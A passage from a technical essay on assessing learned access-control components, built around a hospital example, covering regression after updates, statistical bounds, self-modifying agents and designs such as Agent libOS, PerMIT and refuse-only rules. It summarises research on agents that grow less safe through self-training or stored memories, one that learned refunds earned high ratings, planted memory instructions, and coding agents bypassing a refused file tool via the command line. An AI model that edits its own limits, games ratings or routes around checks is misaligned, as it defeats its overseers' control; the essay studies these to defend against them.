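Security products show the same pattern when they are retrained. Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, updated detectors every three months and looked for programs that the previous version had classified correctly and the new one got wrong. With two common methods for preventing forgetting, an average update caused the detector to miss about 3.4 per cent of malware that it had previously caught, but to newly block only 0.4 to 0.5 per cent of harmless apps. Harmless apps outnumbered malware nine to one, so a set of 10,000 would include about 34 newly missed malicious apps and 40 newly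 blocked harmless ones. A single count of changed decisions would not have shown that the error rate was much higher for malware.

Averages hide these reversals because

change in accuracy = share of answers corrected − share of answers broken

An update that corrects 5 per cent of a model's answers and breaks 4 per cent counts as a one-point gain in accuracy. Ghiani and colleagues penalised the model during training for departing from the old version's answers, especially the correct ones. With one of the methods, this reduced newly missed malware from 3.4 to 1.2 per cent, while overall detection fell by less than one percentage point.

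In *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion*, Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026) tested network intrusion detection on thirteen replays of real traffic in time order. Always installing the retrained model did no net harm, but a net figure can hide individual attacks that the retrained model missed and the old one would have caught. They also stress that a drift alarm shows only that traffic has changed, not that the retrained model is better.

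Rented models can change even if the customer does not retrain them. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked language models to decide whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. When GPT-4.1 was given identical prompts a year apart under the same dated identifier, its overall pattern of bias differed (p = 0.005), although no single effect passed the strictest test. Facchini could not tell from the outputs what the supplier had changed. Replacing a DeepSeek model with its successor had a more obvious effect, raising the share of pitches funded from 59 to 74 per cent.

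Changes can also happen much faster. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, regularly asked models to repeat Wikipedia articles. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on one topic concerning Israel rose from 20 to 60 per cent without any announcement. Each topic had only about ten articles, so the rise reflects few decisions, but a hospital that tested its supplier's model once a quarter could easily miss such a change.

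For now, the assessor should compare every decision in the replay set. Reviewing only the requests on which the new model is unsure would save work, but it could miss decisions that the update made wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested this idea on five pairs of successive language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, low confidence identified newly wrong answers fairly well when the researchers already knew which answers the old model had got right, but only a little better than guessing when they didn't. On programming tasks, other signals often worked better, but none was best everywhere.

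### What a clean sample proves

If a model wrongly grants a share p of all requests, the chance that n independent requests contain no wrong grant is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that a clean sample leaves plausible at 95 per cent confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a review of 10,000 requests finds no wrong grants, the upper bound on the rate of wrong grants is about 3 in 10,000. At the hospital, which handles 1,000,000 requests a day, that allows up to about 300 wrong grants a day. If the review finds one wrong grant, the bound rises to about 470 a day.

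To bound the rate of wrong grants at one a day, the assessor would need to review about 3,000,000 requests and find no wrong grant. At one a minute, this would take 50,000 hours, or at least 25 years of one person's work. The assessor can more practically replay three days of traffic through the old and updated versions and review only the requests that the update newly grants. If none of these grants is wrong, the update has probably added no more than one wrong grant a day. The comparison would miss any wrong grants that both versions make.

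Both calculations assume that the requests are independent and resemble future traffic. Hospital requests often are not independent, because one misclassified clerk may produce hundreds of identical errors. If 10,000 requests come from 500 people, and each person's requests tend to be all right or all wrong, the effective sample size is closer to 500. The bound is then about 0.6 per cent, or 6,000 errors a day. When there is drift, future traffic no longer resembles the sample. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) points out that statistical guarantees for automated decisions no longer hold when the inputs or the meaning of the labels change.

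Even a perfectly representative sample provides little information about rare requests. If the on-call anaesthetist makes 20 cross-ward requests a night, a random sample of 10,000 from that day's traffic has an 82 per cent chance of containing none of them. The sample provides even less information about hostile requests, because an attacker doesn't choose requests at random and can repeat a single wrongly granted request as often as they like. Checking for deliberate poisoning requires the separate test with planted requests.

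### Combinatorial coverage

In *Interaction Explosion* (2019), Rick Kuhn points out that the original reference monitor assumed each access decision would depend on only a few variables. Systems that interact with the outside world depend on far more, and their failures often involve combinations of conditions that were absent from the training data. Kuhn proposes using combinatorial methods to measure how well test conditions reflect the range of real ones.

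One such measure is combinatorial coverage. It treats each field of a request as a factor and counts which combinations of values appear in the test data. For combinations of t fields,

coverage = combinations of t values in the replay set ÷ all valid combinations of t values

A replay set can cover every pair of values in a combination without testing the whole combination. For "anaesthetist, night shift, other ward", it could include an anaesthetist at night, an anaesthetist on another ward and a night nurse on another ward, but no anaesthetist working at night on another ward.

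Coverage is useful when there are too many possible requests to test, because the number of small combinations of values stays manageable. With 20 fields of ten values each, there are 10²⁰ possible requests but only 19,000 pairs of values. Each request contains 190 pairs, so a few hundred well-chosen requests can cover all 19,000. Covering all 1,140,000 combinations of three values takes at least 1,000 requests. If the model has only a few fields with a few values each, the assessor should test every possible request instead.

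A related measure, which *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines, compares two sets of data:

share missing = combinations in new traffic but not in the replay set ÷ combinations in new traffic

A value of 0 means the replay set contains every combination now in use, and 1 means it contains none. After the ward merger this share would probably jump, showing the assessor that the old replay set no longer represents the hospital's requests. The calculation doesn't require knowing the right answers, so the hospital can run it every night.

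High coverage does not show that the decisions are correct. A model may handle a combination correctly in the one request that contains it and fail when a fourth field changes. The assessor must also divide continuous values, such as time of day, into bands, and a fault may affect only part of a band. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* (2023) acknowledges that other researchers have criticised the use of coverage for deep learning. Coverage also does not give a probability of error, because the assessor chooses the requests deliberately and the 3/n bound applies only to random ones.

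The hospital therefore needs a random replay set to support the statistical bound and a second, constructed set. The constructed set should cover every valid combination of three values that includes a sensitive record type, as well as each exception in the written policy, such as the anaesthetist's. It should also include the answers the policy requires.

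## Checking whether the system can change its own rules

A replay set can show that decisions have changed, but not whether the component caused the change. Self-modification means that a system's own actions change its code, weights, memory, rules or settings. The hospital's small model already does this, because it trains every night on its own access grants that drew no complaint.

Suppose w₂ has reached 0.35, so the model only just grants a night nurse's request for a record on another ward. Each grant of this kind closes a tenth of the gap between w₂ and 1. After ten of them,

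w₂ = 1 − 0.65 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.77

The model now grants these requests by a wide margin, although nobody has checked whether any of the ten grants was right.

### Three kinds of self-modification

The hospital's model learns from its own outputs. An agent (a model that acts through software tools) may instead write memories or skills that it uses later, while its weights stay fixed. A skill is a stored procedure or piece of code for a particular task. Some agents can also edit the code or settings that limit them.

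| What the system does | What changes | On whose authority | Does the 1972 requirement forbid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on its own outputs | Weights | An administrator approves the training, but not the resulting weights | Unclear, but the old certificate no longer describes the mechanism |
| Writes memories or skills it later uses | Text or code that the model reads before deciding | The operator approves the memory feature, but not each entry | Yes, if subjects can cause an entry that changes decisions; otherwise unclear |
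| Edits the code or settings that limit it | The code or settings | Nobody's; usually someone has left a permission open | Yes |

An agent that edits its own limits is in the same position as Anderson's malicious user, whatever its reasons. This is an ordinary protection failure, and the usual remedy is to run the program that enforces the limits as a separate process with its own credentials. The agent's account cannot modify that program's code, settings or software libraries, and administrators make changes through an account that the agent cannot use. These restrictions don't interfere with the agent's work, because its job doesn't include changing its limits.

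An assessor can check this by logging in with the agent's credentials and trying to write to each file. They should also try indirect routes, because an agent that cannot edit the limits may still be able to start the script that installs new ones.

Removing write permission does not work for training or memory, because both need to write to function. MITRE's strict integrity policy would forbid most agent memories, just as it forbids the hospital's retraining, because their contents come from less trusted sources. An operator who wants either feature therefore has to control what the component writes as well as where.

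The strict test can miss some of these changes. For example, a model that invents its own practice tasks and trains on the answers would pass, because its weights would change in the same way whatever the subjects did. The assessor therefore also needs to compare the component's decisions with and without its own writes.

### Agents that became less safe through their own work

Several research teams have made this comparison, but none tested access control. The closest thing they measured was whether an agent refused harmful instructions. Newer models have replaced the ones they tested, so the size of the effects may be different in current models.

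In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied Absolute-Zero, a method that retrains a model on coding problems it sets itself. Every model they tested responded safely to harmful prompts less often after this training. They also ran the training themselves for 200 steps, testing every ten, and found that the rate of safe responses fell gradually. The problems the model set itself contained nothing openly harmful. Additional safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe responses only from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its original level.

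Memory can have a similar effect without any change to the weights. The same researchers let a coding agent work through three rounds of software tasks and store the strategies it had learned. Afterwards, the agent refused 54.4 per cent of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4 per cent, and the share of these requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent.

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models only harmless tasks, on websites or in a simulated household, and let them store what they learned. Every model then carried out more harmful tasks than before on all three sets of such tasks. To test whether longer prompts explained the increase, the researchers ran a control that replaced the stored experience with extra instructions of the same length. The table shows the percentage of harmful web tasks that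 five of the models carried out.

| Model | Before | With stored experience | With extra instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The control rules out length as the main cause. Zhao and colleagues read the cases that had turned unsafe and found that the stored experience mostly described how to complete a task, not when to refrain. Storing refusals as well made the agents safer, but they completed fewer harmless tasks. A hospital component might likewise lean towards granting access if most of its stored decisions are grants, and storing many refusals might cause it to delay treatment.

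The change can also be sudden. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it became much less safe. Shortly before, it had received a high rating after refunding a customer who made an unreasonable request, and had begun to associate refunds with high ratings. Each test used only ten queries, so the measurements are rough. But a hospital component that learned from staff ratings could go wrong in the same way, since people are probably happier when they get the record they asked for.

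Instructing agents to treat memories as reference material helped only partly. In scenarios where past success pointed towards the wrong action, the instruction reduced unsafe responses from 71.8 to 51.4 per cent on average.

Skills carry a related risk. Shao and colleagues gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair invited the agent to build a tool, and the second made careless reuse of that tool dangerous. For example, a tool for unpacking archives might be harmless until someone supplies an archive that overwrites system files. On average, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5 per cent of cases. The researchers built each pair around a known weakness, so the rate would probably be lower in ordinary work.

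### Testing with and without the memory

An assessor can copy a test from Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*:

1. Give the agent a long series of harmless tasks and save copies of its memory along the way.
2. Run the same test requests against every copy, without letting the agent store anything from them.
3. Run each request again with no memory at all.
4. Attribute a violation to the memory only if the agent behaved safely without it and the unsafe content can be traced to a stored item.

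Without the third step, it is easy to blame an agent's memory for violations it didn't cause. The researchers ran agents on real emails from Enron, the energy company, written as the company approached collapse. Violations rose over time even for an agent with no memory, because the emails became more sensitive. Someone who tested only the agent with memory would have attributed the whole rise to memory.

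In simulations of a medical practice and a university registrar's office, violations caused by memory generally rose as the memory grew. They reached 30 to 50 per cent of test requests in designs that searched widely through old entries. In a design that used mainly recent entries, the rate stayed mostly between 10 and 20 per cent. These rates come from a stress test using requests that had caused trouble in a pilot run. Violations also rose with randomly chosen requests, but at lower rates.

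Checking each memory for errors would not have prevented all of these violations. In one case, an assistant had seen that one employee received £15,000 in severance and another received £25,000. It stored a summary giving that range for European staff, then promised a third employee £20,000. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a slower version of this problem, semantic drift, in which repeated summarising makes a stored fact less accurate.

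Unrelated memories can also affect whether an agent acts safely. Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested coding agents that had saved a note describing how to do a routine task in a way that would expose passwords or other credentials. As the researchers added unrelated, harmless notes to the memory, the agents exposed credentials more often in all seven combinations of model and platform. With GPT-5.4, the rate reached 10 per cent on one platform and 30 per cent on the other. None of the agents warned that the action was unsafe.

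### Agent libOS

One response is to let the agent change but keep its permissions outside its control. In *Agent libOS*, Zhang (2026) built a software layer between an agent and the files, programs and services it uses. The agent may learn skills, write tools and start copies of itself, but none of this gives it new rights over anything that already exists. Rights come only from capabilities, which are records issued outside the agent's control that allow a particular process to do particular things to a particular resource.

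Suppose a hospital agent writes itself a tool for reading cardiology records. When it calls the tool, the layer works as follows:

1. It identifies the exact record and operation.
2. It checks that the agent has a capability for this operation, that the operation falls within the limits set for the current task, that a fixed policy or a person approves it, and that the agent has not used up its budget. All of these conditions must hold, so a person's approval cannot make up for a missing capability.
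3. If data would leave the system, it checks separately whether the recipient may receive data that sensitive.
4. It records what it is about to do, checks the permissions again, and carries out the operation.
5. It records the outcome. If a crash leaves the outcome unknown, it does not automatically try again.

The new tool can therefore read only what the agent could already read. A copy of the agent gets the same rights or fewer, and restoring a saved version does not restore permissions that an administrator has since withdrawn.

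Zhang tested this with 33 scripted tasks, some of which included attempts to gain rights through new tools, copies or saved versions. The full system performed 119 actions, none of them unauthorised, and it wrongly denied none. A simple wrapper around the agent's tools allowed 20 unauthorised actions out of 29. A wrapper that asked for confirmation allowed 20 out of 64, so the confirmation step stopped none of them. Removing the separation between processes' memories let two unauthorised actions through, and removing the limits on copies let one through.

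These tests do not amount to a proof. Zhang deliberately kept the wrappers simple, and the scripts tested the software layer, not a model's judgement. A smaller test with a real model found no safety failures in 12 runs.

Zhang's trusted computing base includes the operating system, the Python interpreter, the database, the programs that provide access to files and services, and the people who approve requests. Anderson requires the mechanism to be small enough to analyse completely, and this is a lot of code to trust under that requirement. Zhang also warns that the layer is not an operating-system sandbox, so an ordinary program the agent is allowed to run may bypass it.

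For access control, the main weakness is that a permitted action can still be wrong. A component that decides emergency requests needs permission to release records, and a bad memory could lead it to release the wrong one. Agent libOS would stop that release only if a separate rule limited what the component could release.

### PerMIT

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) controls how stored information can influence an agent. It uses a protected model that plans and calls tools but cannot see untrusted memory, and a reader model that can search this memory but has no tools.

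Suppose the hospital's agent opens a referral letter in which an attacker has planted a false address for a specialist. A week later, an administrator asks the agent to send that specialist a patient's record.

1. PerMIT stored the letter as untrusted when the agent opened it. The protected model received only an acknowledgement.
2. The reader now searches the memory and finds the false address. The protected model receives a handle, which stands for the address without revealing it.
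3. The protected model passes the handle to the tool that sends records. PerMIT stops the call and shows a reviewer the exact address, where it came from, and the administrator's request.
4. If the reviewer refuses, the agent sends nothing. If the reviewer accepts, PerMIT makes a trusted copy of the address for use with that tool and leaves the original marked as untrusted.

The protected model can also write notes and read them back without confirmation. Those notes give it no authority to use sensitive tools.

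Jiang and colleagues prove two properties. The first, Action Integrity, is that every value reaching a sensitive tool is either exactly what the user typed or exactly what the user confirmed for that tool. The second, Reasoning Integrity, compares two runs that have the same starting point, typed inputs, random numbers and schedule, but may have completely different untrusted memories:

same display record ⇒ same behaviour by the protected model

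The display record contains everything PerMIT showed for review and every decision the reviewer made. Untrusted memory can influence the protected model only through what appears in this record. This restriction is a form of noninterference, as Goguen and Meseguer defined it, with one permitted exception for influence through the record.

Jiang and colleagues checked the core of both proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step. The result covers runs of any length and any strategy the protected model might follow. But it applies to a mathematical model of a single-user system, so a hospital would still have to show that its software matches that mathematical model.

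Both proofs assume that PerMIT labels each item by its true source, never alters a stored item, and displays values faithfully. The Action Integrity proof also assumes that reviewers accept only values they intend to use. It does not guarantee that a language model acting as reviewer will do this.

The researchers also tested PerMIT against planted instructions that take effect in a later session. No attack succeeded when language models were the reviewers. However, even when PerMIT accepted everything, at most 10 per cent of attacks succeeded on the four main models, so the test gives little evidence about how well the reviewers would resist a determined attacker. The reviewing models also rejected 3 to 34 per cent of harmless requests.

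A hospital would have to adapt the design, because PerMIT trusts whatever its user types. Someone typing a reason for emergency access is a subject, so the hospital should treat that text as untrusted and let only administrators act as PerMIT's user. An approval covers a value and a tool but not a purpose, so the agent could reuse an approved address to send a different patient's record. Neither theorem prevents the protected model from recording that night staff's emergencies are usually genuine and relying on that note when it judges the next one.

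Screening memories before storing them is a weaker defence against the people whose access a hospital has to restrict. *MemSentry* (Roy and Basu, 2026) scores each proposed memory by its source, its wording and the parts of the system it could affect, then accepts it, sends it for human review or quarantines it. The best version made the right decision in 91.7 per cent of computer-generated scenarios. It caught every outside attack, but only because a rule quarantines everything from unverified outsiders.

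For a harmful memory, the formula multiplies the predicted damage by 1 − T, where T is the trust placed in the source. A verified employee has T = 1, so the result is always zero, and most of the hospital's subjects are verified employees. Roy and Basu therefore rely on the wording and human review to catch insiders, but they found that similar wordings with opposite effects were hard to tell apart.

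### Following each write to a later decision

The inventory of write paths starts from a decision and works backwards. To find self-modification, the assessor starts from the component and works forwards.

1. **List everything the component can write.** This includes files, databases, logs, tools, and messages to other programs. The list should come from the actual permissions of the component's account, because the design documents may leave some out.
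2. **Follow each item to a later decision.** The assessor finds out which programs read the item, what they write, and which programs read that. Planting a harmless, unique phrase in each store and searching for it later can reveal routes that nobody documented.
3. **Require an outside authority at every link.** This must be someone who is entitled to change access decisions, whom the component cannot impersonate, and who approves the specific content passed on.

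One approval at the start of the chain is not enough, because a later step can change what the content means. Someone could have approved both severance payments as accurate without approving the promise to the third employee. Nobody could read a million training records a night, so an administrator has to test and approve the specific weights that training produces.

Suppose the hospital lets its emergency model keep notes and draft ward guidance. The check might find the following:

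| What the component can write | Route to a later decision | Outside authority | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of its decisions | Nightly training turns grants into new weights | An administrator approved the schedule, but not the weights | Fail |
| Notes on past emergencies | The model reads them before the next decision | None | Fail |
| Draft ward guidance | A ward manager publishes it, and the model later retrieves it | The manager may publish guidance, but not change access | Fail |
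| Threshold file | The service reads it when it starts | None; the write permission is left over from installation | Fail |
| Temporary files | None; the service deletes them unread | Not needed | Pass |

The hospital can fix the threshold file in minutes by removing the permission. An administrator could approve each piece of guidance before the model can retrieve it. The notes are harder to fix, because approving every entry might take longer than judging the emergencies by hand. If the hospital cannot spare anyone to approve the entries, it should turn the memory off.

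## Choosing where a learned component may sit

The hospital may never manage to close every write path to its model, so an assessor should also work out how much harm someone with complete control of the model could do. The harm depends mostly on what the system does with the model's output.

Suppose the hospital holds 500,000 patient records, and its written rules let one nurse open 400 of them. The table compares four places where a designer could put a learned component.

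| Placement | Worst result of complete tampering | What the hospital must trust | What it loses in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises an administrator, who decides | Any access the administrator can be persuaded to approve | The administrator's judgement and sources of fact | Speed, because people can review only a small share of requests |
| Can only refuse what written rules allow | The nurse can open all 400 records, or none | The rules, the data they depend on and the program that applies them | Legitimate access that the rules did not foresee |
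| Grants access, with frozen weights | The nurse can open all 500,000 records | The weights, threshold and inputs, and everyone who supplied training data before approval | Adaptation when the hospital changes |
| Grants access and keeps learning | The same, and ordinary requests may be enough to cause it | All of that, and everyone whose behaviour becomes training data | Little flexibility, but the certificate is out of date after one night |

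Freezing a model that grants access, such as the network in Deep Learning Based Access Control, removes some ways to cause the worst result and makes a checksum useful again, but the worst result is just as bad.

Advice from a learned component is safe only if the administrator would notice when it was bad. Groschupp and colleagues showed phone users a model's decisions and the reasons for them. In 220 cases, the model would have granted an app's request that the user had refused. After reading the explanation, users agreed with the model in 27 per cent of these cases. Nobody had tampered with the model, and the researchers could not tell whether its explanations were right or merely persuasive.

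Reviewing requests also takes time. If the hospital sent 1 per cent of its 1,000,000 daily requests to administrators, and each took a minute to review, it would need about 21 people working eight-hour days. Advice is more practical for rule changes, which are far less frequent.

### Why a refuse-only component cannot widen access

Let R be the set of requests that the written rules allow and L the set that the learned component allows. Each request specifies a user, a record, an action and a context. If the system grants only the requests that both allow, then

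granted = R ∩ L

Everything in the intersection of R and L is also in R, so the system never grants a request outside R, whatever L contains. This remains true if the component retrains every night, if it has drifted, if someone has poisoned it, or if an intruder has replaced it with a program that approves everything.

The proof also shows that an attacker who controls the component can make L equal to any subset of R, so the system may grant everything in R, nothing, or any selection in between.

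Suppose the nurse's job requires 40 of her 400 records, and a well-trained component keeps her close to those 40. An attacker with full control of the component could expose all 400 records, but no others. The attacker could also block the 40 she needs and stop her from working.

This arrangement would have prevented Carl's unapproved access. If the written rules limit him to patients on his own ward, he cannot open a record on Ann's ward, however high Bob's requests raise the weight w₂. Bob could still affect which of the permitted records Carl can open, so the mechanism as a whole would fail the strict test of tampering.

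*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* applies the same intersection to AI agents that change after a user has authorised them. A good track record may justify letting an agent use more of what the user originally allowed. But if the agent can produce that track record itself, the track record can reduce only the expected exposure, not the worst case. For the same reason, the hospital can report that its component usually keeps the nurse to about 40 records, but it can guarantee only a limit of 400.

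### What the proof assumes

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Individuation*, proved a version of this result that allows for imperfect enforcement. They consider an agent that learns new skills, and even its own safety principles, but cannot write to the fixed limit or to the program that enforces it. The probability that the agent ever exceeds the limit is at most the sum of three probabilities:

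- that the checking program misjudges what an action will do;
- that an action bypasses the check or exploits a fault in it;
- that someone replaces the stored policy without detection.

None of these depends on how wrong the agent's learning is. The theorem does not show that the three probabilities are small, so the assessor has to investigate each one.

A checking program can misjudge an action if it relies on the action's name. At the hospital, an action named "open record 17" might also display the records of the patient's relatives. Qin and colleagues tried 32 disguised versions of forbidden actions on several checkers. A checker that looked for suspicious names and wording let 75 per cent through, while one that traced what each action did as it ran let none through.

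Bypasses are common in current products. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and found access checks in individual tools instead of around the whole process. An agent could therefore use the command line to make a change that its file tool had refused. A hospital would have the same problem if it applied its access rules in the records application but let a reporting tool read the database directly.

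The rules also depend on data. If the learned component can edit the staff rota, it can change R without editing the rule file, so the assessor should check whether the component can write any data that the rules read.

Finally, the proof covers one request at a time. Qin and colleagues give the example of an agent that is allowed to read a secret and send data over the network. Each action is permitted, but together they can leak the secret. A nurse who is allowed to open records and email other hospitals presents the same risk.

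Sharma and Shah (2026), in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, warn that checking each action separately cannot prevent such combinations of actions, and that judging a whole history may require another probabilistic model. A fixed rule can handle simple cases, for instance by blocking a session from sending email outside the organisation once it has opened a sensitive record. Like the Chinese Wall policy, this rule depends on past behaviour but can only remove access.

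### Sha's simple and complex components

Lui Sha proposed a similar arrangement for control systems in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex component that nobody can fully verify handles most of the control, while a simple, verified one guarantees the most important properties. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes this as keeping the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

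Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but not a fast one. They can still use the fast one if a small, verified program lets it rearrange the items but not add, remove or change any. When the fast program finishes, the system checks that the list is in order. If the list is out of order or the program takes too long, the slow program does the sorting. The result is always correct, whether the unverified sorter is a program or a person.

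Checking whether a nurse really needs a record is much harder than checking whether a list is in order. Flight control, as Sha describes it, is a closer comparison, because a computer often cannot tell whether a steering command is correct either. The computer can still carry out the command safely if the aircraft will stay within the range that a simpler controller can handle. The Boeing 777 has a sophisticated controller of its own and a simpler one based on the older 747's.

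The comparison is limited because a hospital cannot undo a disclosure the way an aircraft can return to stable flight. The rules should therefore let the nurse read only records that the hospital could tolerate her seeing in the worst case.

Sha's design also guarantees a minimum level of service, since the slow program sorts the list if the fast one fails. A refuse-only component offers no such guarantee because someone who tampers with it can block all work. The hospital can add one by defining a guaranteed set F, inside R, that the component cannot refuse:

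granted = F ∪ (R ∩ L)

Whatever happens to L, the system now grants everything in F and nothing outside R. If F contains the records of the 30 patients assigned to the nurse on this shift, she can access between 30 and 400 records even if someone tampers with L. The on-call anaesthetist, whose access the drifting model withdrew, would also have kept that access if F had included the anaesthetist's requests. However, the component can no longer stop anyone from misusing access that F guarantees, including a thief with the anaesthetist's password.

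The hospital must also decide what happens when the component does not answer in time. Falling back on the written rules alone keeps work going and does not make the worst case worse, since complete tampering would already expose all 400 records. But crashing a program is usually easier than poisoning it, so the hospital should investigate every such failure.

### The case for keeping models outside the trusted base

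Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, argue that a language model is a poor foundation for security because it makes the trusted computing base probabilistic. They give three reasons. A monitor that refuses 99 per cent of unauthorised requests leaves 1 per cent for an attacker to exploit. Nobody can prove that a language model will always enforce a policy. Attackers can also search systematically for inputs that look harmless but produce the wrong decision.

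The first reason carries more weight when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

Reducing the chance of success from 63 to 1 per cent would require an error rate of about 1 in 10,000. Limiting each user to five attempts would instead reduce it to about 5 per cent, although several colluding users would have a better chance.

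Real attempts are seldom independent. A model with no randomness that refuses a request once will refuse it every time, so repeating it gains nothing. An attacker who learns from each refusal and rewords the request may have a much higher chance of success than 63 per cent. The calculation mainly shows that an average error rate of 1 per cent, which would be excellent in most uses of machine learning, offers little protection against a persistent attacker.

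Christodorescu and colleagues recommend using reliable information from outside the model to correct its decisions. They cite SkillFence, which uses a person's browsing history and installed apps to catch a voice assistant's misunderstandings. They describe building a provable defence on a probabilistic base as a "challenging—perhaps impossible—task".

Sharma and Shah apply this view in their design for an agent operating system, which they define as a system that manages agents on top of an ordinary operating system. The design keeps language models, retrieval models, summarisers and classifiers outside the trusted base. It treats their outputs as proposals, and a policy check must allow any action that affects the outside world before it happens. The check must be deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same decision.

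They concede that some policies still depend on classifiers, for example to identify sensitive data. This exception can defeat the proof. Suppose a hospital rule lets only the treating team read psychiatric notes, and a model labels which notes are psychiatric. Someone who causes the model to miss a psychiatric note has widened R, even though the rule is unchanged. The hospital could instead restrict every note written by the psychiatric department and let the model add restrictions to other notes but never remove any. The guarantee would then cover the department's notes, and the model's labels would provide extra protection for other notes.

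Li and colleagues similarly find that rules written in a model's prompt meet none of Anderson's three requirements. Using another model to check permissions doesn't solve the problem if the agent can write some of the text the checking model relies on.

*Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (Gong, Samawi and Medda, 2026) compared three designs on 36 simulated attacks, including changed recipients, expired authority and reused approvals. With no independent check, all 36 attacks succeeded. When the software running the agent made common checks itself, 20 succeeded. When a separate, deterministic program had to approve each exact transaction, none succeeded. All three designs accepted the eight legitimate transactions. However, the test used no language model, and the researchers expected exactly zero successful attacks wherever a check was mandatory. The results therefore show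 that the prototype works as designed, but they don't measure how often real attacks would succeed.

### The case for letting models decide

Written rules have serious weaknesses too. They go out of date, and they often grant too much access because nobody knows in advance exactly what a person will need. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, explain why predicting these needs is especially hard for agents. Permissions set at installation assume the designer knows what data a program will use, but an agent works this out during the task. Asking the user each time would interrupt the work the agent was supposed to automate.

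Although they oppose relying on models, Christodorescu and colleagues give the good example of an agent told to comment on issue 745 in a software project. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, and do nothing else. No administrator could write such a narrow rule before the user chose the task.

People also make poor decisions about access. A study by Groschupp and colleagues included six requests that were clearly unnecessary for what the app was doing. Most users refused only four of them, and users granted access in 45 per cent of all individual decisions on the six. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 refused all six, but Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 refused only three, so the advantage over users depended on the model.

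A system can also leave uncertain cases to a person. In the same study, GPT-4o had to report 100 per cent confidence to grant access, but only 50 per cent to refuse it. With these settings, it decided 64 per cent of requests and never granted one that the user would have refused. However, in 30 per cent of its decisions it refused access that the user would have allowed. The researchers chose the settings using the same data, so GPT-4o might wrongly grant some requests in new data. GPT-4.1's confidence did not indicate whether users agreed with each other, so the method may not work with another model.

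Wu and colleagues trained an assistant on the choices of 205 people, combining each person's history with the preferences of similar users. It predicted their decisions with 85.1 per cent accuracy, or 94.4 per cent for high-confidence predictions. Without the person's history, accuracy was 66.9 per cent. These are good results for saving users trouble, but accuracy here means agreement with people who often granted too much or too little access. Wu and colleagues also assume that the assistant is not malicious.

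Most of these benefits do not require a model that can grant access by itself. A component that can only refuse access can still take context into account and narrow a rule that is too broad. For the software project, a model could propose a permission covering only issue 745, and an ordinary program could check that the proposal stayed within what the user was allowed to do.

A refuse-only component cannot grant legitimate access that the rules omit, so the choice depends largely on how often people need such access. If 200 requests a day fall outside the hospital's rules but deserve approval, and an administrator needs five minutes for each, two people can handle them. At 20,000 a day, the hospital would need about 200 people, and it should probably widen the rules instead. Five minutes may also be too long in an emergency, but the rules can cover emergencies directly, for example by letting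 any doctor on duty declare an emergency and then open records one at a time.

### AgentKernel and models inside the trusted base

Some secure designs include learned models. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a security layer that controls everything an agent reads, remembers and does. The layer's trusted base includes two classifiers built on language models. One filters incoming text before the agent sees it, and the other helps decide which actions to permit.

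Zou and colleagues list this as a limitation. They have not yet measured how well the classifiers resist attack in this role, and they acknowledge that one classifier's failure could spread to other parts of the system. They suggest investigating whether the ordinary checks are strong enough without the classifier for actions.

When one agent delegates work to another, a cryptographic signature sets a fixed limit on the new agent's permissions, which cannot exceed the first agent's. Later policies can remove permissions within this limit but cannot add any beyond it. A classifier that wrongly approves an action should therefore be unable to extend the agent's authority past the limit, though it may permit a harmful action within it. Zou and colleagues have not yet formally verified this property or tested the whole system under attack.

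Whether a model belongs to the trusted base depends on the policy it could break. The hospital might make three different promises about the nurse:

| Promise | Refuse-only component | Refuse-only, with a guaranteed set | Model that grants access |
|---|---|---|---|
| She never opens a record outside her 400 | Model outside the trusted base | Outside | Inside |
| She can always open her assigned patients' records | Inside | Outside | Inside |
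| She opens only the records her job requires | Inside | Inside | Inside |

An assessor should ask for the access guarantee in writing before accepting a claim that the model is outside the trusted base. A vendor may have proved that a nurse cannot open more than 400 records while advertising that she can open only the records she needs. The advertised guarantee still depends on the model, wherever the designer has put it.

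### When broad rules make the limit nearly worthless

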